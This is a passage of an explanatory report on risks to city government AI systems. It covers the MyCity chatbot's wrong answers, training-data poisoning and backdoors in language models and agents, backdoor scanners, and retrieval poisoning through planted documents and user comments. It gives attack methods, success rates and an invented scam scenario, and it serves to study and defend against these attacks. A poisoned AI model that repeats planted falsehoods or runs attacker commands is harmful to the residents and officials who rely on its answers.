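# Data poisoning, prompt manipulation and vendor lock-in in city AI systems

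## How city AI systems get their data, instructions and software

City governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer residents' questions, process applications, sort repair requests and analyse camera footage. Technology companies supply much of the software, contractors set it up, and residents, landlords and other governments supply many of the documents it processes. A city can lose control of such a system in several ways. Data poisoning is deliberately planting false or harmful material in the data that a system learns from or looks up. Prompt manipulation is using words to steer a system away from its operator's purpose, either by typing them in directly or by hiding them in something the system will read. Vendor lock-in is when a customer depends on a supplier because leaving would cost more than staying, even if a better offer exists.

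### What cities use AI for

Public chatbots are the city AI systems that residents notice. New York's Department of Youth and Community Development has run one since 2020 to answer questions about after-school and family programmes, and it handles about 2,100 requests a day, according to City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). Its answers are preset, so the worst it can do is pick the wrong one. Newer chatbots generate a new answer each time, so they can give wrong answers that nobody wrote.

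Document-processing assistants summarise, classify and check submitted files for a human case officer. Mt. Lebanon, Pennsylvania, a town of 35,000, has used AI to cut its invoice processing from a week or more to a couple of days, according to ICMA, the association of city and county managers. Similar tools check building and planning applications. *AI in Local Government*, which CivAI wrote with the National League of Cities in March 2026, lists Los Angeles as one of three cities that use AI to speed up permits.

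Other tools sort what residents send in. Since December 2025, users of New York's app for 311, the city's non-emergency line, have been able to upload a photo of a problem. The software suggests matching request types, and when the user picks one, a partly completed form opens. The city describes the tool in the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), an inventory that a local law requires. The inventory also lists a camera analytics product from Axon, the maker of police body cameras. It scans video for events such as a vehicle entering a restricted area and emails an alert to city staff. Automated licence plate readers, which read and store the plates of passing vehicles, are also a form of camera analytics.

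City employees also use general chatbots that may never have gone through a purchasing process. For Cascade PBS's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025), reporters obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from cities in Washington State. In Bellingham, the mayor's assistant pasted a state agency's call for grant proposals into ChatGPT and asked for a letter supporting one applicant. About half the sentences in the final letter matched the chatbot's output in whole or in part. None of the records the reporters reviewed disclosed the use of AI.

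### How widespread it is

Adoption figures come from surveys that asked different people different questions, and many are older than they appear. For English councils, the main source is the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), based on a survey that closed in February 2025. Among councils that replied, 95 per cent were using or exploring AI, and 83 per cent were using or exploring generative AI, which produces text or images. Of the councils using or exploring AI, 68 per cent were paying outside suppliers or in the process of buying from them. Only a third of councils replied, and those with AI work to report may have been more likely to respond. *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils* (Eichler, 2026) describes a later study of 208 councils across the UK, which found many still at the earliest stages.

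*AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026) reviewed 101 published British case studies, 62 of which named a technology. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Microsoft's office software, was named 14 times, more than any other product. Fenning's interviewees attributed this to convenience, since most councils already had Microsoft software and could add Copilot to an existing subscription.

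*How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan, 2026) gives two often-repeated figures for the United States: 96 per cent of mayors are interested in AI, and 9 per cent of local governments have a formal policy on it. The 9 per cent figure matches a 2024 University of Maryland survey, so it probably understates the current share. In the same survey, 5.4 per cent of local governments called AI a high priority. There is little newer evidence. Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments, heard from 54 city officials, and 44 per cent of them were experimenting with generative AI, according to *AI at the Local Level* (Grace, 2026).

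A larger survey, by the MissionSquare Research Institute, covers about 2,000 state and local employees, so its results are not specific to cities. It found that 46 per cent used AI at work and 17 per cent used it daily. In an interview with ICMA, the institute's researcher said that about 60 per cent had received no training from their employer, and that 28 per cent said people rarely or never reviewed the AI's results.

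New York's inventory listed 86 tools at 19 agencies in 2025, up from 55 tools a year earlier. Federal counts are a poor substitute for city ones. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty American cases and found that federal agencies used AI mostly for surveillance and enforcement, while cities used it mostly for everyday services. Thirty cases cannot show how common each use is, but they suggest that the two levels of government are buying different things.

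### The parts of a system

Most newer tools are built around a large language model ("the model" for short), a program that produces text in reply to text. A developer trains the model on large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. The developer does this before a city buys access, and the city normally cannot inspect the training text. Many entries in New York's inventory describe the training data as proprietary to the vendor.

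A city shapes the model's behaviour through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives before any user input. The instructions for a city chatbot might be to answer only questions about city services, link to the relevant page and avoid giving legal advice. Residents usually don't see these instructions.

Training ends well before residents start asking questions, so a fee that the council changed last week is not in the model. Retrieval can supply such information by searching a document collection, called the knowledge base, for passages that seem relevant to a resident's question. The knowledge base is often the city's own website and files. The software gives the passages to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer using the system prompt, the passages and the question, all of which it receives as text.

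An agent is a model that can also use tools, for example to send email, change records or start payments. Maricopa County in Arizona launched Mari, a public chatbot that uses an agent, in June 2026 after testing 11,000 prompts. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) describes how a coordinating agent built on IBM's models sends ordinary questions to a retrieval component and location questions to mapping tools from a second company, Esri. When a resident asks for the nearest facility, the tools convert the home address to a point on a map, calculate its distance to every facility in a dataset and return the closest. These tools only look things up. Outside influence would be more serious in an agent that can change records or make payments.

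### One application in an imagined city

Eastmere, a fictional city, helps tenants who have fallen behind on their rent. A tenant asks the city's chatbot whether she qualifies, uploads an application and waits for a case officer to decide. A contractor has joined the chatbot, a document-processing assistant and an agent into one system. The table shows what people outside city hall supply at each step of her application.

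| Step | Outside data | Outside instructions | Outside software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch, the contractor sets up the system | Text by countless strangers, which the developer used for training | The developer's built-in rules; the contractor's draft of the system prompt | The model and the cloud service that hosts it |
| The tenant asks whether she qualifies | State rules and a charity's guide, which sit in the knowledge base beside the city's own pages | Whatever the tenant types | The search tool |
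| She uploads her application | Her lease, her payslips and a letter from her landlord | None that the city intends, though a file can hide some | The upload portal |
| The assistant summarises the file and gives it an urgency label | The same documents | The contractor's checklist | The document-processing product |
| The agent checks her records, emails the landlord for a missing page and updates the case | A county benefits record; the landlord's reply | The contractor's settings for what the agent may do | The agent, email and case-record software |
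| The case officer decides, and the agent drafts a payment for approval | The landlord's bank details | None | A finance system from a second supplier |
| Later, the contractor retrains the urgency labels on past cases | Old applications, with officers' corrections | The contractor's choice of which cases to include | The retraining service |

Eastmere's own staff contribute the city's web pages, edits to the system prompt, corrections to the labels and the decision itself. Among the outsiders, the developer and the contractor answer to the city through contracts, either directly or through an intermediary, and the state has legal authority over some of the rules. The landlord has no such contract or authority, yet his letter goes into the same model as the state's rules. The letter and the rules differ in provenance, meaning where a piece of information came from and with what authority.

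Real supply chains look much like this. For example, New York's inventory lists Microsoft as the supplier and IBM as the builder of the 311 photo tool. One exception is the city's child-welfare agency, which lists no vendor for the models that help it choose which investigations to review and trained them on its own records.

### Attack, error and dependence

Suppose Eastmere bars landlords from refusing tenants who pay with rental assistance, but the chatbot tells the tenant that landlords may refuse. If somebody planted a false page in the knowledge base to produce that answer, this is an attack, because a person deliberately made the system misbehave. If the page was correct and the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, this is an ordinary, unintended error. The tenant sees the same answer either way, but city staff would have to look for the cause in different places.

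A city can depend on a supplier even when every answer its AI system gives is correct. The dependence becomes a problem when Eastmere wants a correction that only the contractor can make, because the contractor then sets the price and the schedule.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners with local rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud service and, by 2025, used a model from OpenAI. The consultancy EY was the contractor. City Hall promised trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), by the nonprofit newsroom The Markup and the local outlet THE CITY, was the first account of the chatbot's answers. The chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which labour law forbids, and that shops could refuse cash, which city law forbids. It also said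 that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Quartz found on the city's website that turning away tenants on rental assistance has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* quotes at length the chatbot's answer about tips. The answer began with an accurate account of the city's rules on reporting tips, then wrongly concluded from them that an employer may keep a portion. A search of the knowledge base for planted material would have found nothing, because the chatbot made the mistake in drawing a conclusion from its source.

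The city responded by adding warnings, and by early April 2024 the web page advised visitors not to treat the chatbot's answers as professional advice. But when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. A tenant lawyer had asked it whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord does not make repairs, and got a flat no. The reporters then asked it the same question twice, word for word, and both answers differed sharply from the one the lawyer got, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

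The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 2025) still criticized inconsistent responses. When auditors asked about business waste disposal, they got a refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response.

The chatbot's failure rate is disputed. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer rated it badly. The city instead divided the complaints by all responses, which gave about 2 per cent. Neither figure is reliable, because annoyed users may be more likely to rate an answer, and the city's method counts everyone who stayed silent as satisfied. The city also claimed that over 95 per cent of answers were accurate. The auditors recalculated the August figures using every question asked and got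 between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent, which means at least one question in fourteen did not get an accurate answer.

Neither the reporters nor the auditors described any tampering, so the public evidence points to error rather than an attack. This is limited reassurance, however. When the auditors recommended structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, the city replied that it already did this, but the one-page summary it produced of a 2023 test had too little detail for them to assess.

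The chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and its running costs are unclear. The $100 million in the audit is for the whole MyCity portal, which about 50 vendors worked on. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026 and faced a $12 billion budget gap, said the chatbot cost around half a million dollars and was "functionally unusable". A member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested ending the chatbot to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani made his remarks on 28 January, according to VICE's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot*, and by 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and was sending visitors to its main website.

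New York got rid of this system in about a week, even though it relied on outside suppliers. The system provided information, much of which the city already published elsewhere. Eastmere could not switch off its housing-aid system as easily, because it handled open applications, case records and rent payments.

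## Poisoned training data

Training-data poisoning means deliberately tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST's definition, an attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or changes examples. Planting a false page in a chatbot's knowledge base is a different attack because it doesn't change the model.

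### Poisoning and other bad data

Training data is poisoned when someone plants data in it to change what the model does. Suppose a city trains a model on past complaints to predict where housing inspectors will find violations. If a landlord files fifty invented complaints about a rival's buildings to change the predictions, he has poisoned the data. The data can also have flaws that nobody introduced to influence the model. It is biased if tenants in one district rarely complain because they distrust city hall, and the model will then underestimate violations there. It contains honest mistakes if a clerk types in wrong addresses, and it is out of date if landlords have since repaired half the buildings.

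All of these can leave similar rows in a database, so a city may not know which problem it has. But the remedies differ, because careful data entry permanently reduces mistakes, while an attacker can study a new check and work around it.

NIST classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack lowers accuracy on all inputs until the system is useless. In an early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on spam emails that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Operators can usually spot such an attack because the accuracy they routinely measure drops.

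A targeted attack changes the model's output only for cases the attacker has chosen. When the target is a whole group, such as every building in one district, NIST calls the attack subpopulation poisoning. The number of poisoned examples it requires is proportional to the size of the group, however large the rest of the dataset is. NIST describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against and cites an impossibility result for defenses against subpopulation poisoning.

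A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. The attacker usually has to act twice, first to plant training examples containing the trigger and later to include the trigger in the finished model's input. In Eastmere, the fictional city with the housing-aid system, a contractor's employee could mark every old application that contains a certain odd phrase as urgent. After retraining, anyone who knew the phrase could use it to jump the queue. Triggers can also be physical objects. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned face recognition systems so that sunglasses or earrings caused errors.

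How an attacker can poison training data depends largely on whether they control the labels, the right answers attached to the examples. An Eastmere tenant writes her own application, but a case officer labels it urgent or not urgent. An outsider in her position can supply poisoned examples but can't choose their labels. NIST calls this a clean-label attack. Clean-label backdoors typically take more examples than backdoors planted by someone who controls the labels. An insider who can edit the labels can flip them.

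### The experiment with 250 documents

Developers first pretrain a large language model on vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on smaller, selected sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers used to measure poisoned pretraining data as a percentage of the whole dataset. This made large models look safer, because even 0.1 per cent of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

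In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, and the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

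The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text, and 250 documents produced a rise of more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it.

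The paper's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share | About one token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the standard data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 14,000 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
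| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

Because gibberish is a crude behaviour, the team also resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success better than their percentage did.

The fine-tuning experiments used a more dangerous backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless certain trigger words followed. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In the version where the model switched to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset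 held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the model is trained. In one test, changing the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example adjusts the model, raised the number from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

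The researchers put the 250 documents into the training data themselves, so the study did not show that an outsider could get them into a real developer's data. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and none of the models went through a realistic version of the later training that commercial models receive. The study also did not test complicated behaviour, so it is unclear whether making a model misstate one housing rule to one city's tenants would take more than 250 documents.

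### What a city trains

Most cities buy a finished model, so its pretraining data is the supplier's responsibility, and suppliers often refuse to disclose it. A city is more directly exposed when a contractor fine-tunes a model on the city's letters and past decisions. One person could perhaps write 50 to 90 poisoned examples in a day. As Souly and colleagues point out, developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied poisoning web pages.

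Cities also use smaller models that learn from local records, such as the one that assigns Eastmere's urgency labels and those at New York's child-welfare agency. A model that learns from complaints is even more open to poisoning, because anyone can file a complaint.

Poisoning the inspection model could take little effort. Suppose the model divides next month's 100 inspections between two districts in proportion to last month's complaints. Each district sends 100 true complaints, so each would get 50 inspections. If somebody adds 50 false complaints from one district, that district accounts for 150 of 250 complaints, or 60 per cent, and gets 60 inspections. The other district gets only 40, although its buildings have not changed.

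The harm comes after the attacker has stopped, and it lasts for as long as the false complaints remain in the training data. If both districts send 100 true complaints the following month, inspectors look into 60 from one and 40 from the other. One complaint in five was false, a far higher share than in the language-model experiments, but the dataset is so small that fifty online forms are enough to reach that share.

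A tenants' association that helped residents file 50 extra genuine complaints would shift the inspections by the same amount. The data would then represent the city's housing unevenly, or perhaps more accurately, but the complaints would not be an attack. Real models use more than the number of complaints, so the shift would rarely be this simple.

Attackers can also poison sensor data. Operators of industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and valves, use detectors that learn what normal readings look like. Readings drift as equipment ages, so operators often retrain the detectors on recent data. NIST describes an attack in which the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period, so that the detector learns to classify them as normal. A real attack can then go undetected. A city that runs its own waterworks could face this, although the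 research NIST cites covers industrial systems in general.

### Whether the threat reaches cities

Poisoned language models are a concern for city hall only if an attacker can reach the training data and plant enough material in it. The effect must also survive the developer's later training, and somebody must want to use it against a city.

The best recent evidence on attackers' access to training data concerns the comment sections of ordinary websites. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that developers use for training, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In their simulation, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying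 the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent, or one successful attempt in roughly 750.

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training data would take comments on about 190,000 pages, which an attacker could post automatically. Graf and colleagues did not post on live websites, where spam controls would stop some attempts. They also tested only one open set of filters, and commercial developers have their own. Their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment were many times longer, so 250 short comments may not have the same effect.

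More ambitious backdoors seem to need far more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent download and run an attacker's program. On more than nine in ten test prompts, their strongest attack produced the command in at least one of 32 tries. It required poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, or roughly half a million documents. At the survival rate for comments, an attacker would have to post on hundreds of millions of pages. With 2,500 documents and a different, rarer trigger, the agent ran the command on fewer than two prompts in a hundred. It is therefore well established that a small number of documents can plant a simple backdoor, but doubtful that so few could plant the kind that could do a city serious damage.

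The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues found that simulated safety training removed most of their German backdoor, and nearly all of it in one model. But they knew what the backdoor did, so they could counter it directly by training the model on German questions with English answers. A real developer would not know which examples to use. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which shows a model better and worse answers to the same prompt, disabled a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate by more than half but left much of it intact, and a version designed to persist kept most of its effectiveness.

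The two pretraining studies from 2026 found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points, and instruction tuning reduced the effect to 2.6 points. Smaller models retained more of the effect. Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained more of the backdoor, which persisted through every stage of clean training.

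The results may differ because the teams planted different things. Much of a model's other training data can affect its general opinion of a company, but a rule tied to a specific trigger can survive if no later example mentions that trigger. Both teams used models far smaller than those a city would buy today, so neither trend is conclusive. Developers can expect later training to weaken many kinds of poison, but they cannot rely on it to remove a backdoor.

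For a supplier's model, the weakest premise is that an attacker would have a motive to poison it. Anyone able to poison a model with millions of users would probably have more valuable targets than a housing office, and anyone who wants one city's chatbot to give a wrong answer has easier ways to do it. However, a finding by Hu and colleagues makes a focused attack easier to imagine. They used ordinary file paths containing a company's name as a trigger, and paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents also activated the backdoor. The attacker did not have to send the trigger, because the victim's own computer supplied it. A city's name might work in the same way, although Hu and colleagues did not test one.

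For most cities, poisoning is more likely in the smaller local models than in language models, even though the published experiments concentrate on language models. The city asks residents and landlords for the training data, so they already have access to it. A few dozen entries can matter, and no safety training follows that might remove their effect. The motives are also plain, since a landlord may want inspectors to visit a competitor and a residents' group may want its potholes fixed first.

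The documented cases fit this pattern, but they come from technology companies. NIST says poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world and gives three examples. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, to make it misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them.

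None of NIST's cases involves a city. An earlier survey, *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, 2020), followed its account of Tay with a municipal system, Citibot, which residents of North Charleston, South Carolina, could use to ask questions and request repairs. The survey called such systems vulnerable because they take in data from citizens, but it described no attack on Citibot. The risk to cities is an inference from laboratory work and incidents elsewhere. A city that never checks its training data would have trouble noticing an attack.

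### Defences and their limits

A city can record where each training example came from, and who changed it, at little cost if it starts early. If inspectors later find that fifty complaints were false, staff can trace the sender, delete everything from that source and retrain the model. NIST describes a more technical version, poison forensics, which works back from a bad output to the training examples that caused it. The city's records don't show whether a complaint is true, and they cover only the data the city holds, not a supplier's pretraining text.

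Filtering is meant to remove poisoned examples before training. Some filters look for examples that differ from the rest, and others drop an example if adding it makes the model less accurate. According to NIST, filters work better when the attacker controls a large part of the data and worse against small, stealthy attacks. Filters can also remove genuine data. After a storm, for example, a city may receive two hundred nearly identical but genuine reports of flooded basements, which a filter could mistake for an attack.

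The problem is harder for developers of language models. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. But many of the poisoned documents used by Hu and colleagues read like routine technical notes and contain nothing that would trigger a filter.

A city can check its model against a trusted test set that the attacker cannot edit. To build one, inspectors could visit a few randomly chosen buildings each month, regardless of complaints. If they find violations equally often in both districts, the city has reason to investigate a model that sends 60 per cent of inspections to one of them. The visits take inspectors' time, and a small test set provides little evidence about small groups. If a neighbourhood makes up 1 per cent of 500 test cases, the city has only five buildings on which to judge how the model treats it.

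Testing is also poor at exposing backdoors, since the test data is unlikely to contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Researchers have therefore built tools that search the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data and looks for recurring strings. It then checks whether any of these strings dominates the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

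Results are worse when the trigger is less clearly defined. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, that a poisoned model will leak its trigger, on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 text samples from the model was related to the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and found that no method reliably exposed every backdoor. Trying candidate words one at a time did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger in their list of about 24,000 candidates, and a city's auditor could not be sure that a list contained it.

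Most cities could not run these scans themselves. Microsoft's tool needs the model's files, which a city does not have if it uses the model through a supplier's online service. The city could ask the supplier for scan results, and it could limit the damage from a poisoned model by requiring human approval before an agent runs commands or makes payments.

For models trained on residents' reports, the city can limit how much each contributor counts. If a single account sent all 50 false complaints and the city counted only one per account each month, the totals would be 101 and 100, and each district would again get 50 inspections. An attacker with 50 accounts would defeat the cap. The city could require proof of identity, but that would deter tenants who fear their landlord. A strict cap would also undercount a tenant who has no heating, a broken lift and mould in the bedroom.

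## Planted documents and mass-produced comments in what a system reads

Even a city that never trains a model decides what its chatbot looks up. Retrieval poisoning means planting documents in a knowledge base, or on pages a system searches, so that the system repeats them in its answers. The attack can start working as soon as the search software indexes the planted document, and it ends when staff find and delete every copy.

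### How a planted passage reaches the answer

Portugal's national assistant, which opened in January 2025, uses the government's gov.pt portal as its knowledge base. The portal covers more than 2,300 public services, according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026).

Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts each page into passages called chunks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) used chunks of 128 to 512 characters, from a sentence or two to a paragraph. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents what the chunk is about. When a resident types a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too.

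The software scores each chunk by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the question's. A common score, cosine similarity, multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. If each vector had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a page about rent help at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A page about dog licences at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12) / (5 × 5), or zero. The software sends the highest-scoring chunks, often five or ten, to the model along with the question. Some systems add a reranker, a slower program that reads each candidate together with the question and reorders the list.

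These scores measure relevance, so a false passage on the right subject can rank as high as a true one. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) explain that an attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the planted passage and the passage then leads the model to the attacker's answer. In their simplest version, the planted text opens with the expected question, word for word, so that it closely matches what the user asks. About thirty words follow that present the false answer as fact. On one benchmark, the question alone produced the attacker's answer 3 per cent of the time, the false statement alone 69 per cent, and the two together 97 per cent.

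Suppose Eastmere's knowledge base includes flyers that community groups submit through an online form. A scammer submits three with a false phone number. A tenant asks the chatbot which number to call for rent help, and the system retrieves five passages. The scores below are invented.

| Place | Passage | Score | Number it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted flyer | 0.93 | False |
| 2 | Planted flyer | 0.91 | False |
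| 3 | City page on rent help | 0.88 | Correct |
| 4 | Planted flyer | 0.86 | False |
| 5 | Charity's guide to the documents a tenant needs | 0.79 | None |
| 6 (not retrieved) | City's list of contacts | 0.77 | Correct |

The flyers take three of the five places and push out the city's contact list. The model receives the false number three times and the correct one once. Zou and colleagues tested this by varying how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. With three planted texts, the model gave the attacker's answer to 78 to 84 per cent of questions, depending on the benchmark. With one, it still did so 44 to 54 per cent of the time, so Eastmere's swindler would have had a fair chance with a single flyer.

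### From five planted texts to one

The original PoisonedRAG experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, and planted five texts for each question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions, respectively. A collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages offered no real protection either, because a planted text competes only with the few passages on the same subject.

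Five planted texts can fill all five retrieved places, leaving the model with no other text to use. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) considered this unrealistic. They checked 50 ordinary questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five, so five planted ones would outnumber them. Planting that many also takes more resources and is easier to notice. Their attack uses one text, which dismisses the correct answer as outdated and says the latest data confirm the false one.

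Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tried a version of this attack on four kinds of system, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Korn planted one text for each of 921 questions in a collection of 2.68 million passages and, for comparison, planted false passages that used no tricks. The table gives the attacks' success rates on questions that each system had answered correctly from clean documents.

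| System | How it reads | Ordinary false passage | Crafted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | Takes the top ten passages once | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Debate | Gives each of ten passages to a separate agent, and the agents argue | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Searching agent | Searches again as often as it chooses | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Recursive system | Writes code to sort and compare about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

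Before the attack, all the systems were about 92 per cent accurate except the debating system, which often gave no definite answer even with clean documents. A city that compared them only on ordinary accuracy would therefore have missed a large difference in security. The recursive system may have done best under attack because it reasoned better, or simply because thousands of clean passages surrounded the planted one. Korn's design could not separate these explanations.

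Korn meant the ordinary false passages to represent outdated pages and conflicting policy documents, which any organisation may have. Plain retrieval found these passages for only about 61.5 per cent of questions. When it found one, the model adopted the false answer about half the time.

Answers to city questions may be harder to protect than these benchmarks suggest. A model's training data may include who wrote a famous song but is unlikely to include Eastmere's application deadline, so the model has little basis for rejecting a planted page. City fees and income limits also change regularly, so a false notice that last year's figure is out of date looks routine.

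More realistic search software weakens older attacks but not newer ones. Nie and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded 84 to 93 per cent of the time in a simple system, but only 12 to 17 per cent of the time once the system cut documents into chunks and reranked them. Chunking scattered the planted message, and the reranker preferred chunks that answered the question on their own. When the researchers planted documents in which every chunk made sense by itself, the success rate rose to between 89 and 96 per cent. They tuned these documents on open models from the same family as the target's reranker, but an attacker might not know which family a city's supplier uses. *DenialRAG* (2026), which also tested single planted documents, found that no attack or defence was strongest across all models and datasets, so a city can't estimate its own risk from any one of these percentages.

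In the experiment closest to government work, *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) took 2,742 passages from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, and generated 430 attacks by altering their dollar amounts. Some changes were as small as one dollar, and others imitated the previous year's figures. A filter that compared vectors missed 81.6 per cent of the attacks, because vectors capture a passage's topic but hardly register its amounts. In a related test, raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the similarity between the two versions at 0.9998.

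Patil's own program extracts each figure and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the collection, and it caught all 430 changes. But he altered only figures that appeared in at least two places, so the result does not cover a fee that a city states on a single page. The program also failed when a number was spelled out in words. Patil assumed that the attacker was an insider with permission to edit. He used eight questions and a very small model to test whether a model would repeat the wrong figures.

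Residents also ask about city services using general AI tools that search the open web, where an attacker needs no access to the city's files. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report. They added about 13 words to the search result for one page that anyone can edit or comment on, such as a Reddit thread. They altered the result before it reached the agents and did not change the live web. The agents received the altered result in 57 to 76 per cent of runs. In those runs, 38 to 51 per cent of the reports mentioned a product or business that the researchers had invented. In one example, an agent recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin after the researchers added twelve words.

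City analysts could face the same problem with data. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI research agents included planted findings in their final write-up without any caveat in 49.56 per cent of runs. The agents almost never noticed the poisoning. Different prompts changed which dataset they retrieved but did not help them recognise a poisoned one.

### The uploads of November 2025

All these experiments assume that the attacker can get a document into the collection. In November 2025, outsiders did something similar on government websites, but they posted advertisements instead of false answers.

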